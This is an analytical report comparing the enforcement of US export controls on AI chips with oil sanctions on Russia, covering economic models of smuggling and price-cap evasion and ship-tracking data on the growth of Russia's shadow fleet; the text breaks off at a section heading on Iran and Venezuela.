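# Demand pressure and the enforcement of AI compute restrictions, with lessons from oil sanctions

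## What is restricted, by whom, and what demand pressure means

Export controls and sanctions are laws by which governments limit who may buy or sell a good, usually to weaken a rival or change its conduct. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. With its allies, it has also restricted trade in oil from Russia, Venezuela and Iran, in Iran's case on and off for decades. Traders evade both sets of rules for profit, so the strength of demand directly affects how long a restriction lasts. Demand pressure is how much extra restricted buyers will pay, or a shortage makes all buyers pay, for a good whose supply the rules limit. It rises when a Chinese company offers a reseller in Singapore 50% more than the usual price for a server, or when a war takes unrestricted oil off the market and refiners compete for whatever crude is already at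 sea.

### The chips

An AI chip is a processor that performs a vast number of simple multiplications and additions at once. Most of the chips in dispute are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for video games but which also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. The American company Nvidia designs the best known of them, including the A100, the H100 and the H200. Because a single chip is of little use, manufacturers mount several, commonly eight, in a server, a heavy computer with its own cooling, memory and fast links between the chips. Data centres hold thousands of these servers. Chips therefore often cross borders inside servers rather than loose.

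Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers to fit a huge body of text or images. Developers split that work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and with a tenth of the chips the same job takes roughly ten times as long. Running a finished model takes far less computation per question, but serving all of a model's users every day also takes many chips. A few hundred smuggled chips can supply a university laboratory but do little for a country's standing in AI. Quantity therefore matters most, and analysts measure it in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would supply the same computing power.

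### How a US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the chip controls. It keeps a list of goods with both civilian and military uses, describes each by its technical performance, and requires a licence to send them to certain countries. Very few of these controls are outright bans, so the outcome depends on how BIS reviews licence applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it nearly always refuses, and under "case-by-case" review it may well approve. BIS can move a chip from one review policy to the other while keeping the licence requirement, as it did for chips of the H200's class in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

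Because the list sets performance thresholds, a manufacturer can design chips that fall just below them. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that after the first chip rule, Nvidia made versions of its products for China, the A800 and H800, and slowed the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The sales were legal until BIS rewrote the threshold a year later.

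A second tool, the Entity List, names companies and people whose suppliers need a licence. In this report, a listing means the naming of a ship, company or person on such a list, in export control or in sanctions. A listing covers only those it names. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, which BIS had listed. In November 2020 Huawei sold its phone business, Honor, to a consortium backed by the Chinese government and reportedly transferred research teams and designs with it. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed buying American technology.

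End-use rules depend on what the goods will be used for. An item that needs no licence for a hospital may need one for a supercomputer in China if the exporter has "knowledge" of that purpose. This condition limits a seller's responsibility for how its goods are eventually used, although exporters must make inquiries when they see warning signs that BIS has published.

These restrictions would achieve little if they bound only firms on American soil, because factories in Taiwan make most of the chips and resellers all over Asia handle them. The foreign direct product rule partly addresses this. Under it, BIS claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, which include practically every advanced chip. The licence requirement also covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they operate, so a Chinese firm cannot freely equip its own data centre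 in Malaysia. Crowell & Moring's client note *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) dates this requirement to 17 November 2023. Remote access, which means using chips over a network while they stay in another country, proved harder to cover under rules written for physical shipments.

On 7 October 2022 BIS released the first of the main chip controls, which covered the A100 and H100. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended them to the versions made for China. In April 2025 BIS required a licence for the H20, the next chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The government relented on the H20 in July 2025, and in December President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the stronger H200. BIS put this into regulation the following month. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues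 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026 and is aimed at remote access.

### Embargo and price cap

In an import embargo, the simplest oil sanction, a government forbids its own companies to bring the oil in. Britain and the European Union (EU) stopped importing most Russian crude by sea on 5 December 2022. An exporter can get around an embargo by sending its tankers to other buyers. *Tightening the oil-price cap to increase the pressure on Russia* (Dubrovskiy and Nixey, 2025) describes how the mere expectation of an embargo helped to push up world prices and give Russia record receipts, and how China, India and Türkiye then quickly replaced the lost customers. Russian natural gas was harder to redirect. Gazprom, the country's main gas producer, depended on pipelines to Europe and had too few leading anywhere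 else, so losing European buyers severely damaged it.

The price cap was meant to cut Russia's income while leaving its oil on the market. The EU, Britain, the United States and their partners forbade their firms to ship, insure, finance or broker Russian oil bound for other countries, but exempted oil bought at or below a set price, which for crude was $60 a barrel from December 2022. The EU and Britain have since lowered that price. The cap binds firms such as Greek shipowners and London insurers, not Russia or a refinery in India, so it works only as long as Russian exporters need those firms. Tankers in the shadow fleet, the ships that carry sanctioned oil without Western owners, insurers or other services, can carry oil at any price without breaching the cap.

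Firms prove compliance with attestations, which are signed statements about the price. The European Commission's *Oil Price Cap* (2024) sorts firms by how much they can know about the price. Traders and brokers see it, so they must keep invoices and contracts and pass the evidence on. Banks that finance a particular cargo should ask for those documents where practicable, and may otherwise accept a customer's written commitment. Shipowners and insurers do not normally see the price, so they collect a statement from their customer that the oil cost no more than the cap and keep it on file. OFSI, the British Treasury's sanctions office, includes a model form in its *UK Maritime Services Ban and Oil Price Cap Industry Guidance* (2025), and the form is only a few lines and a signature.

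A European shipowner or insurer who relied on the statement in good faith, after reasonable checks, has broken no rule if it turns out to be false. Few insurers would cover the trade without this protection, but it means that the evidence comes from the people who gain most from falsifying it. The cap also excludes freight and insurance, so a seller can invoice the crude at $60 and recover the rest of its price through an inflated shipping bill. In February 2024 the coalition began to require a new attestation for every voyage and a breakdown of shipping costs on request. This made it more laborious to hide the extra charge, but the breakdown also comes from the traders.

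Sanctions on Iran and Venezuela have relied more on secondary sanctions, penalties that the United States imposes on foreign firms or banks for dealing with a sanctioned party. These can deter a company with no presence in the United States if it needs dollars or American customers. Under any of these regimes, governments can also issue waivers, such as general licenses from the US Treasury, which permit trade that sanctions otherwise forbid.

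### Sellers without buyers, buyers without sellers

Oil sanctions restrict a seller, who must find buyers, while chip controls restrict a buyer, who must find sellers. This explains much of the difference between their enforcement records, starting with where demand pressure shows up in prices.

Few refiners are willing to take sanctioned crude, so those that are can bargain for a discount, the amount by which the oil's price falls below a benchmark such as Brent crude from the North Sea. With Brent at $80 and Urals, Russia's main export grade, at $65, the discount is $15. When oil is scarce everywhere, refiners who had stayed away start to bid, and the discount shrinks. Nvidia, however, has plenty of permitted customers. A Chinese buyer has to outbid them and also pay an evasion network, the brokers, shell companies, carriers and financiers that move restricted goods. Smuggled chips therefore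 sell at a markup, the amount by which their price exceeds the ordinary price, as a fraction of the ordinary price. A $30,000 chip that sells for $45,000 has a markup of 0.5, and the markup grows as demand pressure rises.

Neither price is a reliable measure. *Oil Market Interventions and Consequences*, a Biden-era analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributed the Urals discount mainly to longer and costlier voyages, so the discount can narrow simply because freight gets cheaper. The markup is a worse measure because it rises both when demand grows, which draws in more smuggled chips, and when enforcement tightens, which lets in fewer.

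The asymmetry extends to domestic politics. An oil shortage raises fuel prices for voters in the sanctioning countries, which gives their governments a reason to let sanctioned barrels through. In a chip shortage, American buyers compete with Chinese ones for the same product, so the American buyers have a reason to favour the restriction. BIS's H200 rule reflects this competition by requiring exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay any American order. The push to loosen chip controls comes chiefly from manufacturers who want the revenue and from officials who want something to trade in negotiations with Beijing.

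### Leakage and how enforcement wears down

Leakage means restricted goods, or their use, reaching the parties the rule was meant to exclude, whether legally or illegally. Diversion, the illegal route that appears most often in court cases, means sending goods sold for a permitted buyer or place to a forbidden one. A Chinese developer who rents restricted chips in a foreign data centre also benefits from them, and may have broken no law. The price cap on Russian oil excludes no buyer but is meant to deny Russia revenue above the cap, so leakage there means Russia receiving that revenue.

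The figure of most interest for chips is the leakage share, which is leaked compute as a fraction of all the compute the restricted country holds. It can fall while smuggling grows, if domestic production or licensed imports grow faster. It is hard to estimate because most leakage stays hidden. The interception rate is the share of shipments that authorities stop before the goods reach the forbidden buyer. The detection rate is the share of leaked goods that authorities or journalists discover, even long afterwards. If investigators have traced 10,000 leaked chips, the true number is 20,000 at a detection rate of one half and 100,000 at a rate of one tenth.

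Demand pressure can weaken enforcement in three ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others. Most obviously, it raises evaders' profits. Higher markups let them pay for more shell companies and bribes, and absorb the loss of an occasional shipment. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that rapid growth in demand for AI makes the chip controls hard to enforce for this reason, and that a lucrative trade through third countries appears to be growing. In the oil trade, CSIS found that profits had drawn in a new kind of trading company, based largely in the United Arab Emirates and Hong Kong.

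Intermediaries that used to comply may also stop. These are insurers, shipowners, banks and distributors with legitimate businesses, which turned away risky customers until the business became too valuable to refuse. Few of them need to break the law knowingly. They can ask fewer questions, and both the good-faith protection in the price cap and the "knowledge" standard in export control leave room for that. CSIS reported that much Russian oil traded above the cap even on vessels using Western services, so the paperwork was passing through firms bound by the cap. We cannot tell from the price data how many of those firms were deceived and how many preferred not to look. Intermediaries can also become more cautious. Dubrovskiy and Nixey note that after the United States and the EU sanctioned Russia's state shipping company and some of its exporters, Indian state oil companies and some Chinese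 ports refused to deal with them for a time.

Lastly, the enforcing government may loosen its own rule. When the price cap began, Turkey held up tankers and demanded better proof of insurance, which was roughly what the sanctions called for. Other governments, worried about the effect on the oil market, gave Ankara assurances, and the tankers sailed on. A rule can also loosen automatically. In July 2025 the EU set its cap at 15% below the recent average price of Urals, so a price spike would eventually raise it. A year later the member states had to freeze the cap at $44 before a deadline that could have raised it sharply, as Hürriyet Daily News' *EU locks in oil price cap in new Russia sanctions* reported.

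Loosening is the easiest form of erosion to observe because governments publish it, but demand does not always cause it. On 30 September 2025 BIS extended its company lists to majority-owned affiliates, which would have covered cases like a listed firm's unlisted subsidiary. Six weeks later it suspended the change for a year, according to the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official gazette. The suspension was part of a trade truce with China. That summer, BIS had also dropped a licence requirement for chip-design software after Beijing agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American firms. In both cases the pressure came from China's control over something the United States needed, and it would not have shown up in smugglers' markups.

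## Economic models of evasion when demand is strong

Strong demand raises the markup a smuggler can charge. The simplest way to model evasion is therefore to calculate how risky smuggling must become before the markup no longer compensates for the risk.

### The smuggler's break-even

Take one dollar's worth of chips at the ordinary price. The smuggler pays that dollar, plus a handling cost c for shell companies, false papers and freight, and hopes to sell for 1 + m, where m is the markup. If the shipment arrives, the profit is m − c. If customs officers seize it, the smuggler loses the goods and the handling cost and also pays a fine of F dollars, a total loss of 1 + c + F. With an interception rate of q, the expected profit is

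(1 − q)(m − c) − q(1 + c + F) = m − c − q(1 + m + F).

Smuggling stops paying once q exceeds (m − c)/(1 + m + F). With a handling cost of 10 cents per dollar of goods, the thresholds are:

| Markup | Threshold with no fine (F = 0) | Threshold with a fine equal to the value of the goods (F = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12% | 7% |
| 50% | 27% | 16% |
| 100% | 45% | 30% |

When the markup rises from 25% to 50%, the interception rate needed to stop the trade more than doubles, because the handling cost takes up a larger share of the smaller markup. Fines can make up for missed shipments, but they have to be large. To bring the required interception rate at a 100% markup back down to 12%, the fine would have to be five and a half times the value of the goods, which a shell company with no money will not pay.

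A fine can also come long after delivery, in which case the detection rate matters too. If officers never stop a shipment but prosecutors later trace one in ten, a smuggler with a 50% markup breaks even when the fine is four times the value of the goods. Prison is hard to include in F, and someone who fears it will quit before the expected profit reaches zero, so the thresholds in the table are probably too high.

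A bigger problem is that the formula treats the markup as given, when enforcement itself changes it.

### How enforcement raises the markup

If newcomers can easily join the trade, they will keep joining until the expected profit is close to zero. For a given interception rate, the markup then settles at (c + q(1 + F))/(1 − q), which is just enough to cover the losses. With no fine, if officers raise the interception rate from 12% to 27%, the markup rises from 25% to 50%. The smugglers stay in business because their customers pay for the seized goods through the higher markup.

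The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. Demand is inelastic when this number is below one, which tends to be the case for goods that buyers badly want and cannot replace. In the example, the price rises by 20%, from 1.25 to 1.50. If the elasticity is 0.5, customers receive about 9% fewer chips and spend about 10% more on them. If it is 2, they receive 31% fewer and spend 17% less.

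Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, analysed this problem for drugs. Stricter enforcement raises the price and reduces consumption, but when demand is inelastic, total spending rises, which increases smugglers' revenue though not necessarily their profit. In the chip example, smugglers spend all the extra money replacing seized goods, so they buy about 10% more chips than before but deliver 9% fewer. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes the same effect in its summary of the work, with the resources devoted to trafficking rising even as consumption falls. The smugglers who gain are those with better protection than the rest. A smuggler who loses only 5% of shipments, in a market where the others lose 27%, earns about 33 cents on every dollar of goods.

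In the 2004 working-paper version of *The Economic Theory of Illegal Goods*, Becker, Murphy and Grossman argued that when demand is inelastic, a ban is worth enforcing only if the good has a negative value to society, not just a lower value than its buyers put on it. They added that a tax on legal sales could cut consumption by more than the best level of enforcement would.

This argument applies only partly to sanctions. A government that restricts chips presumably thinks its rival's computing power has negative value, so an export control meets the condition set by Becker and his co-authors more easily than a drug ban does. They also counted the money wasted on trafficking as a cost to society, whereas under an export control much of that waste falls on the rival, which may be what the enforcing government wants. But their point about revenue also applies to sanctions. When buyers are desperate,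 a crackdown increases the evasion network's revenue even while it reduces deliveries.

This account is incomplete, because if newcomers can always join at the same cost, stronger demand raises the volume of smuggling but not the markup. Demand can raise the markup only if smugglers need something scarce that newcomers cannot get quickly, such as trusted brokers or, in the oil trade, tankers.

### The shadow fleet as an investment

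Cardoso, Salant and Daubanes (2025), in *The Dynamics of Evasion*, treat the shadow fleet as a capital stock that Russia builds up over time. Russia can add ships every quarter, but the faster it adds them, the more each one costs.

In their model, Russia can sell a barrel in two ways. If it uses the shadow fleet, it earns the world price minus $15, a discount that reflects longer voyages, worse insurance and similar costs. If it uses Western services, it earns at most the price cap. Its quarterly profit is its income from both channels minus the cost of producing the oil and the cost of new tankers. Russia chooses its sales and fleet additions to maximise the present value of its profits over twenty years, discounted by 15% a year. The world price falls when Russia exports more, but Russian producers ignore this effect. The economists justify this assumption by arguing that the producers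 coordinate poorly.

Before the sanctions, Russia exports 7.4 million barrels a day at $80, and the shadow fleet can carry 2 million. Under a $60 cap, Russia fills the shadow fleet first, since those barrels earn more. It then adds barrels on Western terms until producing one more would cost $60, at a total of about 5 million barrels a day. With less Russian oil on the market, the world price rises to about $97. After that, each new tanker moves oil from Western terms to the shadow fleet, so neither exports nor the world price changes. After about two years, the shadow fleet carries all of Russia's exports. Further ships then add to exports, and the world price gradually falls towards $87.

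The EU had originally proposed a complete ban on Western services for Russian oil, which is tougher than the cap. In the model, a ban cuts exports to the 2 million barrels that the shadow fleet can carry, and the world price jumps to $125. The ban also makes tankers more valuable. Under the cap, space for one more barrel on the shadow fleet is worth about $22, because Russia gets $82 for the barrel instead of $60. That space is worth $76 under the ban, because the barrel sells for $110 after the discount and costs $34 to produce. Russia therefore adds 0.76 million barrels a day of capacity in the first quarter of a ban, compared with 0.54 million under the cap.

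Cardoso and colleagues find that in the first quarter of each policy, Russia earns less under the ban ($5.5 billion) than under the cap ($8.9 billion). In the second quarter it earns more under the ban ($11.7 billion) than under the cap ($10.6 billion), and the ban remains more profitable for Russia until the end of the second year. Over the whole period, Russia does about 2% better under the ban. Each measure reduces its profits by more than 23% compared with no sanctions.

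Russia's poor first quarter under a ban is mostly due to spending on ships. The model's parameters imply that Russia spends almost $10 billion on the fleet in that quarter, compared with about $5 billion under the cap. Without that spending, its oil business earns roughly $15 billion under the ban and $14 billion under the cap, so the ban is more profitable for Russia from the start. The reason is again inelastic demand. The model assumes an elasticity of only 0.125 for world oil demand, so when supply falls, total spending on oil rises, and Russia collects part of the increase on the barrels it can still deliver.

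Lowering the cap works like a milder version of the ban. The fleet grows faster under a lower cap, and between $34 and $69, lowering the cap slightly increases Russia's long-run profits. A cap of $69.35 hurts Russia most, which is well above what Ukraine's supporters wanted. The differences are small enough that the economists call the heated arguments over the cap's level unwarranted. Once Russia sells nothing on Western terms, changing the cap has no effect.

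### Audits and blacklisted tankers

Russia can also cheat by using Western insurance for oil sold above the cap. In the model, this oil sells for the same price as oil carried by the shadow fleet, so only an audit can detect the cheating. If caught, Russia pays a fine and has to sell the oil at the cap.

In this model, cheating stops being profitable when the chance of an audit exceeds the gain from cheating divided by the sum of the gain and the fine. With the $22 gain from above and the $10 fine that Cardoso and colleagues assume, the authorities would have to audit about 69% of the tankers in question to deter cheating. A $50 fine would reduce that to about 30%. The smuggler's formula has the same structure, but the price cap is more lenient because a caught oil trader still gets $60 a barrel, while a caught smuggler also loses the goods.

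In the simulations, stricter audits reduce Russia's profits at first and then raise them. As with a lower cap, this happens because less oil reaches the market and Russia builds ships faster. Between the fifth and nineteenth quarters, Russia earns more when authorities audit every tanker than when they audit one in five.

Governments can also target the ships directly, by putting them on sanctions lists or refusing them entry to ports. In the supplement to the latest version of their paper, Cardoso and colleagues simulate a surprise loss of roughly 35% of the fleet after three years, though the main text now uses a smaller cut. The result depends on whether Russia is still using Western services then. When audits are lax, it still uses them, because cheating has kept the fleet from growing very fast. In that case, the fleet loses 31% of its capacity, and Russia moves those barrels back onto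 Western-insured ships and cheats more. The world price does not change, Russia earns a little less per barrel, and the present value of its remaining profits falls by 1.9%.

With perfect audits, Russia has already stopped using Western services when its fleet is cut by 39%. The cut therefore takes oil off the market, the world price jumps, and the present value of Russia's profits rises by 1.2%. Russia sells some oil at the cap again for a year, but not enough to prevent the price jump. In this model, governments that want to blacklist tankers should therefore leave the Western channel open. If they cut the fleet and tighten audits at the same time, the effects almost cancel out, and Russia loses 0.05%.

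All these effects are tiny compared with the 40% fall in Russia's remaining profits if governments removed the whole fleet and prevented Russia from replacing it. A lower cap would then hurt Russia, as one would expect, because Russia would have no barrels to sell at the world price.

### Why the models disagree

Johnson, Rachel and Wolfram (2023), in *A Theory of Price Caps on Non-Renewable Resources*, reach the more conventional conclusion that a lower cap hurts Russia more. In their model, Russia has limited oil reserves, faces unpredictable prices, cannot borrow freely, and knows that its exports affect the world price. Catherine Wolfram helped design the policy as a US Treasury official, and Simon Johnson did so as an informal adviser.

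In this model, a cap that covers every barrel leads Russia to export more than before, because holding oil back no longer raises the price it receives and the oil it keeps for later is worth less. Such a cap can even lower world prices. In an interview about the version published this year (American Economic Association, *The economics of sanctioning a petrostate*, 2026), Wolfram said that a perfectly enforced $60 cap would hurt Russia as much as losing over half its reserves.

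Johnson and colleagues also model leakage, and find that a shadow fleet able to carry about a third of Russia's normal output removes about two thirds of the harm from the cap. When the world price is between $60 and $120, Russia still exports more than it would without a cap. But when oil is scarce and the price passes $150, Russia stops selling under the cap entirely and exports only what its own fleet can carry, which makes the shortage worse. It loses income in the short run but keeps the oil to sell later. If it expects governments to lift the cap soon, it has even more reason to wait.

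Demand pressure therefore gives Russia a threat, which is strongest when a further price rise would hurt the sanctioning governments most. The economists advise setting a higher cap when there is more leakage. If the shadow fleet can carry a sixth of normal production, a government very worried about price spikes should set the cap at $55 a barrel, and a less worried one at $20. As leakage grows, both should raise the cap towards $100, where it would rarely matter.

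In the model of Cardoso and colleagues, a lower cap can help Russia because they assume that Russian producers ignore their effect on the world price. Such producers export too much for their own collective good, and a lower cap forces them to cut back. A Russia that already restricts its exports to raise prices gains nothing from being forced to do so. In the supplement, a lower cap no longer increases Russia's profits once Russia takes most of its effect on prices into account. The fleet also grows in this model, whereas it is fixed in that of Johnson and colleagues, who concede in a footnote that the capacity to evade is not really fixed. But the growing fleet does not explain why a lower cap can help Russia, since the effect persists, and even gets bigger, if ships are so expensive that Russia never builds any. The fleet's growth instead affects how long a sanction keeps its initial force.

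Turner and Sappington (2024), in *On the Design of Price Caps as Sanctions*, also find that a cap can help Russia, but through the opposite mechanism. Their model has two producers, Russia and a rival, and a single period, so Russia adjusts its use of non-Western ships immediately and there is no early phase when the sanction hurts it most. Because the cap fixes the price of part of its oil, Russia loses less when extra exports push the world price down. It therefore exports more and takes business from the rival. As the cap falls from $71.52 to $56.35, the world price falls and Russia's revenue rises by 19%. If the cap falls further, revenue falls, and at about $42 Russia stops using Western services.

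This result deserves less weight than the others. It requires Russia to sell more oil with Western services after the cap, and Cardoso and colleagues point out that the opposite happened. The figures in Turner and Sappington's calibration also imply that Russia produces about 46 million of the world's 89 million barrels a day, when its real share is around 11%. A producer with half the market has far more power over prices than Russia does, and that power generates the result.

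### How much rests on the elasticities

The claim that a ban helps Russia more than a cap is also fragile, because it depends on a large price spike that other oil producers could dampen by pumping more. In a summary for FREE Policy Briefs, a series on Eastern European economies, the economists say that lower caps benefit Russia only in the absence of any increase in non-Russian supply. In the supplement, Cardoso and colleagues find that the cap and the ban do equal harm when the elasticity of non-Russian supply is about 0.10, meaning that a 10% price rise brings out 1% more oil. Above that, the ban hurts Russia more. The recent estimates they cite run from 0.01 to 0.15, so the threshold is within the plausible range. The ban also hurts Russia more if the elasticity of world oil demand exceeds about 0.23, and estimates of that go up to 0.4.

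At both tipping points, a 1% price rise would reduce Russia's sales by about 3%. *Bystander on the Fence* (2026), a trade model of the sanctions, uses 4.6% for a similar quantity, which would favor the ban.

The discount matters even more. The main model fixes it at $15, but Indian and Chinese refiners would surely ask for more if Russia had no legal alternative. When Cardoso and colleagues let the discount grow with the gap between the world price and what Russia could otherwise get, it starts at about $36 under the ban and settles at about $25, and the ban becomes clearly more damaging than the cap. They estimate that buyers and shippers take about 33 cents of each extra dollar of that gap, well above the 2 cents beyond which the ranking reverses.

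The model also overstates how much oil the cap removes from the market. In the model, a $60 cap makes Russia cut its exports by almost a third, because the last barrel cost $80 to produce before the war. Another of the FREE Policy Briefs puts Russian production costs at $5 to $15 a barrel and reports that export volumes held steady after the cap. If Russia will pump nearly as much at $60 as at $80, lowering the cap removes little oil, so Russia gains little from a higher price. The supplement partly addresses this by making production less sensitive to price. The version that best fits the data is just short of the point at which the ban becomes the more harmful policy.

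The models therefore provide no basis for choosing between a cap and a ban. They are more useful for showing that evasion capacity depends on how much evasion earns, and that a measure that makes each smuggled barrel more valuable also pays for more ships. The lasting damage to Russia comes largely from the cost of evasion, which is $15 on every barrel, so very different sanctions end up doing similar harm.

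The models cannot be used to predict how quickly the capacity grows. Cardoso and colleagues chose the cost of expansion so that the simulated fleet would reach 5.2 million barrels a day after two years. They took that figure from Russian exports to China, India, Turkey and the Middle East, but Western-insured tankers carried some of that oil, so the simulated fleet probably grows too fast. An estimate quoted by Johnson and colleagues has a third of Russian oil still moving within the cap regime in August 2024, when the model has almost none. The simulated expansion is also expensive, at about $20 billion in the first six quarters. The same estimate puts Russia's actual spending at about $10 billion from the start of the cap to 2024.

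## Ship tracking and the speed at which oil evasion formed

In the simulation by Cardoso and colleagues, the capacity of Russia's shadow fleet grows by 3.2 million barrels a day in two years. Ship tracking suggests that the real fleet grew by about 2 million. According to monthly figures in *Russian Oil Tracker* (Dodonov, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2026), shadow tankers carried about 1.7 million barrels a day of crude and refined products in the last quarter of 2022, when the price cap began, and 3.7 million two years later.

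Large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, and analysts match those signals with records of who owns, manages and insures each vessel. Insurance is the most useful sign of Western involvement. Until recently the International Group of P&I Clubs, twelve mutual insurers based mostly in countries that apply the cap, covered about 95% of the world's oil tankers for spills and other liabilities. Ships can switch off or falsify their signals, which hides where they are going more than where they left from. In mid-January 2026, Dodonov and colleagues still did not know where more than a quarter of December's crude was going.

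### Growth by quarter

Dodonov and colleagues work at KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics that argues for tougher sanctions. They count a tanker as part of the shadow fleet if it lacks International Group insurance and has no owner or manager in the sanctioning countries. The quarterly averages below cover crude shipped by sea from Russian ports. The two shares do not add up to 100% because some tankers owned or managed in sanctioning countries also lack this insurance.

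| Quarter | Crude on shadow tankers (million barrels a day) | Share on shadow tankers | Share with Western insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 Q2 | 0.7 | 19% | 74% |
| 2022 Q3 | 0.9 | 27% | 64% |
| 2022 Q4 | 1.2 | 37% | 55% |
| 2023 Q1 | 1.5 | 42% | 55% |
| 2023 Q2 | 1.7 | 44% | 53% |
| 2023 Q3 | 2.0 | 60% | 34% |
| 2023 Q4 | 2.3 | 65% | 29% |
| 2024 Q1 | 2.6 | 73% | 25% |
| 2024 Q2 | 3.1 | 85% | 15% |
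| 2024 Q3 | 2.9 | 90% | 10% |
| 2024 Q4 | 2.9 | 87% | 13% |
| 2025 Q1 | 2.6 | 80% | 20% |
| 2025 Q2 | 2.5 | 73% | 27% |
| 2025 Q3 | 2.7 | 75% | 25% |
| 2025 Q4 | 2.8 | 77% | 23% |

From the start of the cap until mid-2024, shadow tankers carried roughly 0.3 million barrels a day more crude each quarter. In March 2026 they carried 81% of the crude, as Pavytska, Kravtsev and colleagues (2026) report in *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker*.

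The number of ships followed a similar path at first. *Assessing Russia's Shadow Fleet* (Hilgenstock, Hrybanovskii and Kravtsev, 2024) counts fewer than 150 vessels before the cap, 300 when it took effect, 360 during 2023 and 435 in the first quarter of 2024, when 185 carried crude and 250 carried refined products. Figures from the same institute for the first quarter of 2026 imply a fleet of about 346. The decline probably reflects the products trade, where shadow tanker volumes fell from about 1.1 million barrels a day in early 2024 to about 0.6 million in March 2026.

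Hardly any of these ships were new. Hilgenstock and colleagues fitted a decision-tree model to nearly 7,000 tankers to identify the features that distinguished those that joined the fleet in 2023. About 90 had belonged to Sovcomflot, Russia's state shipping company, and had moved to managers in Dubai and elsewhere. More than 200 were over 20 years old, had mostly carried Russian oil before, and would probably have been scrapped otherwise. About 100 more came from European owners and had never carried Russian oil.

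Tankers tend to come up for sale when they are about 15 years old, because their owners have repaid the loans and face another costly inspection. Russia could therefore draw on a large stock of ageing ships, and much of the work of building the fleet was changing their managers and insurers. In mid-2024, Hilgenstock and colleagues estimated that another 503 standard-sized crude tankers were available, 3.6 times as many as Russia still needed.

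### Why the counts differ

Global Trade Review's *Western involvement in Russian oil trade “significant” despite price cap* reported two estimates for early 2023. KSE Institute counted 143 shadow tankers in April, and the data company S&P Global counted 443 in February. S&P's white paper, *Russia’s Shadow Fleet* (2023), included Russian-owned or Russian-registered ships, ships new to the Russian trade since the cap, ships that had switched from Iranian or Venezuelan routes, and ships sold to undisclosed buyers since August 2022, but excluded any that appeared to be complying with the cap. Some of these ships may never have carried Russian oil.

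KSE Institute's own estimates also differ, since it later put the fleet at 300 ships by December 2022. The later method counts every ship that qualified at any time in a quarter. A round trip from the Baltic to India takes about two and a half months, so a one-month count would miss many ships.

The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA, 2023) counts only tankers whose owner and insurer are both outside the countries that apply the price cap. It found 51 such crude tankers in the Russian trade in 2021, 103 by the end of 2022 and 146 by July 2023. *Increase pressure or silently acquiesce*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, drew on lists from the Ukrainian government, the US Treasury and KSE Institute. By its count, the fleet grew from under 100 ships before 2022 to 343 in 2025, or by about seven ships a month. The consultancy Windward counted 2,452 tankers in October 2023,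 but it included any ship with confirmed or possible involvement in any sanctioned trade.

The share of oil on shadow tankers is a better measure than the number of ships, because it gives little weight to a vessel that made one voyage and left. Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that hardly any tankers serve only Russia, Iran or Venezuela, and that part-time or occasional ships carry much of these countries' crude.

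### How long the switch took

The G7 announced the price cap in September 2022. In KSE Institute's monthly data, shadow tankers first carried half of Russia's crude in December, three months later. This was partly because the new rules had deterred owners of Western-insured ships. By January many of those ships had returned, and the shadow share fell to 41%. It rose above half again in July 2023 and stayed there, ten months after the announcement and seven months after the cap took effect.

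S&P Global's figures are close to these. Lin and Perkins (2023) count tankers with no Western insurer and no flag, owner or operator in the G7 and allied countries. By their count, such ships already carried 48% of crude in November 2022, before the cap existed, because Western firms had begun to withdraw voluntarily after the invasion. The share was just under half in May 2023, according to S&P Global (2024), and 60% that September. The switch took about 17 months, measured from the invasion in February 2022.

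But ten months is a poor estimate of how long it takes to build an evasion network. Urals sold for less than $60 a barrel for most of the cap's first months, so Western ships could carry it legally. Lin and Perkins date its rise above $60 to 11 July 2023, and in KSE Institute's data the shadow share jumped from 46% in June to 58% in July. Russia probably had some of the capacity earlier and used it when the cap began to cost money.

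The trade in refined products supports the same conclusion. Shadow tankers spread more slowly there than in the crude trade, and Hilgenstock and colleagues think this is because the cap on diesel, at $100 a barrel, was usually above the price Russia could get. In December 2025, ships with Western insurance still carried 74% of Russia's refined products but only 24% of its crude.

Falling prices brought Western ships back to the crude trade too. G7-linked tankers carried over 39% of Russian crude in June 2025, when Urals was mostly below the price cap (Lin, 2025, *Russian crude exports on G7 tankers hit 19-month high in June*). Their share fell to 20.3% in March 2026 as prices rose (Lin, 2026, *G7 crude tankers withdraw from Russia with Urals rising above price cap*). The shadow fleet's share can therefore fall because oil has become cheaper, even if enforcement has not improved.

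Distance mattered as well. Hilgenstock and colleagues estimate the number of ships a route needs as

ships = (barrels per month ÷ 700,000) × days per voyage × 2 ÷ 30,

where 700,000 barrels is the cargo of an Aframax, the medium-sized tanker that Russia uses most, and the 2 allows for the empty return trip. In May 2023, Russia's Pacific ports sent 28 million barrels to China on voyages of 11 days, which required about 29 ships. Its Baltic ports sent 40 million barrels to India on voyages of 38 days, which required about 145. Per barrel, the Indian route needed three and a half times as many ships.

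Evasion therefore spread first where voyages were short, and since April 2024 almost no crude has left the Pacific ports with Western insurance. CREA calculated that shadow tankers carried 37% of Russian crude in the cap's first eight months, although they made up only a quarter of the tanker capacity in the trade. It concluded that Russia still depended heavily on European shipping and that talk of a vast shadow fleet had helped Putin. That conclusion was fair in mid-2023 but out of date within a year. In the first eight months of 2024, shadow tankers made 800 voyages with Russian crude, compared with 374 by G7-linked tankers, according to CREA's *Ensuring an ecological disaster* (2024).

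### Iran, Venezuela and the second network

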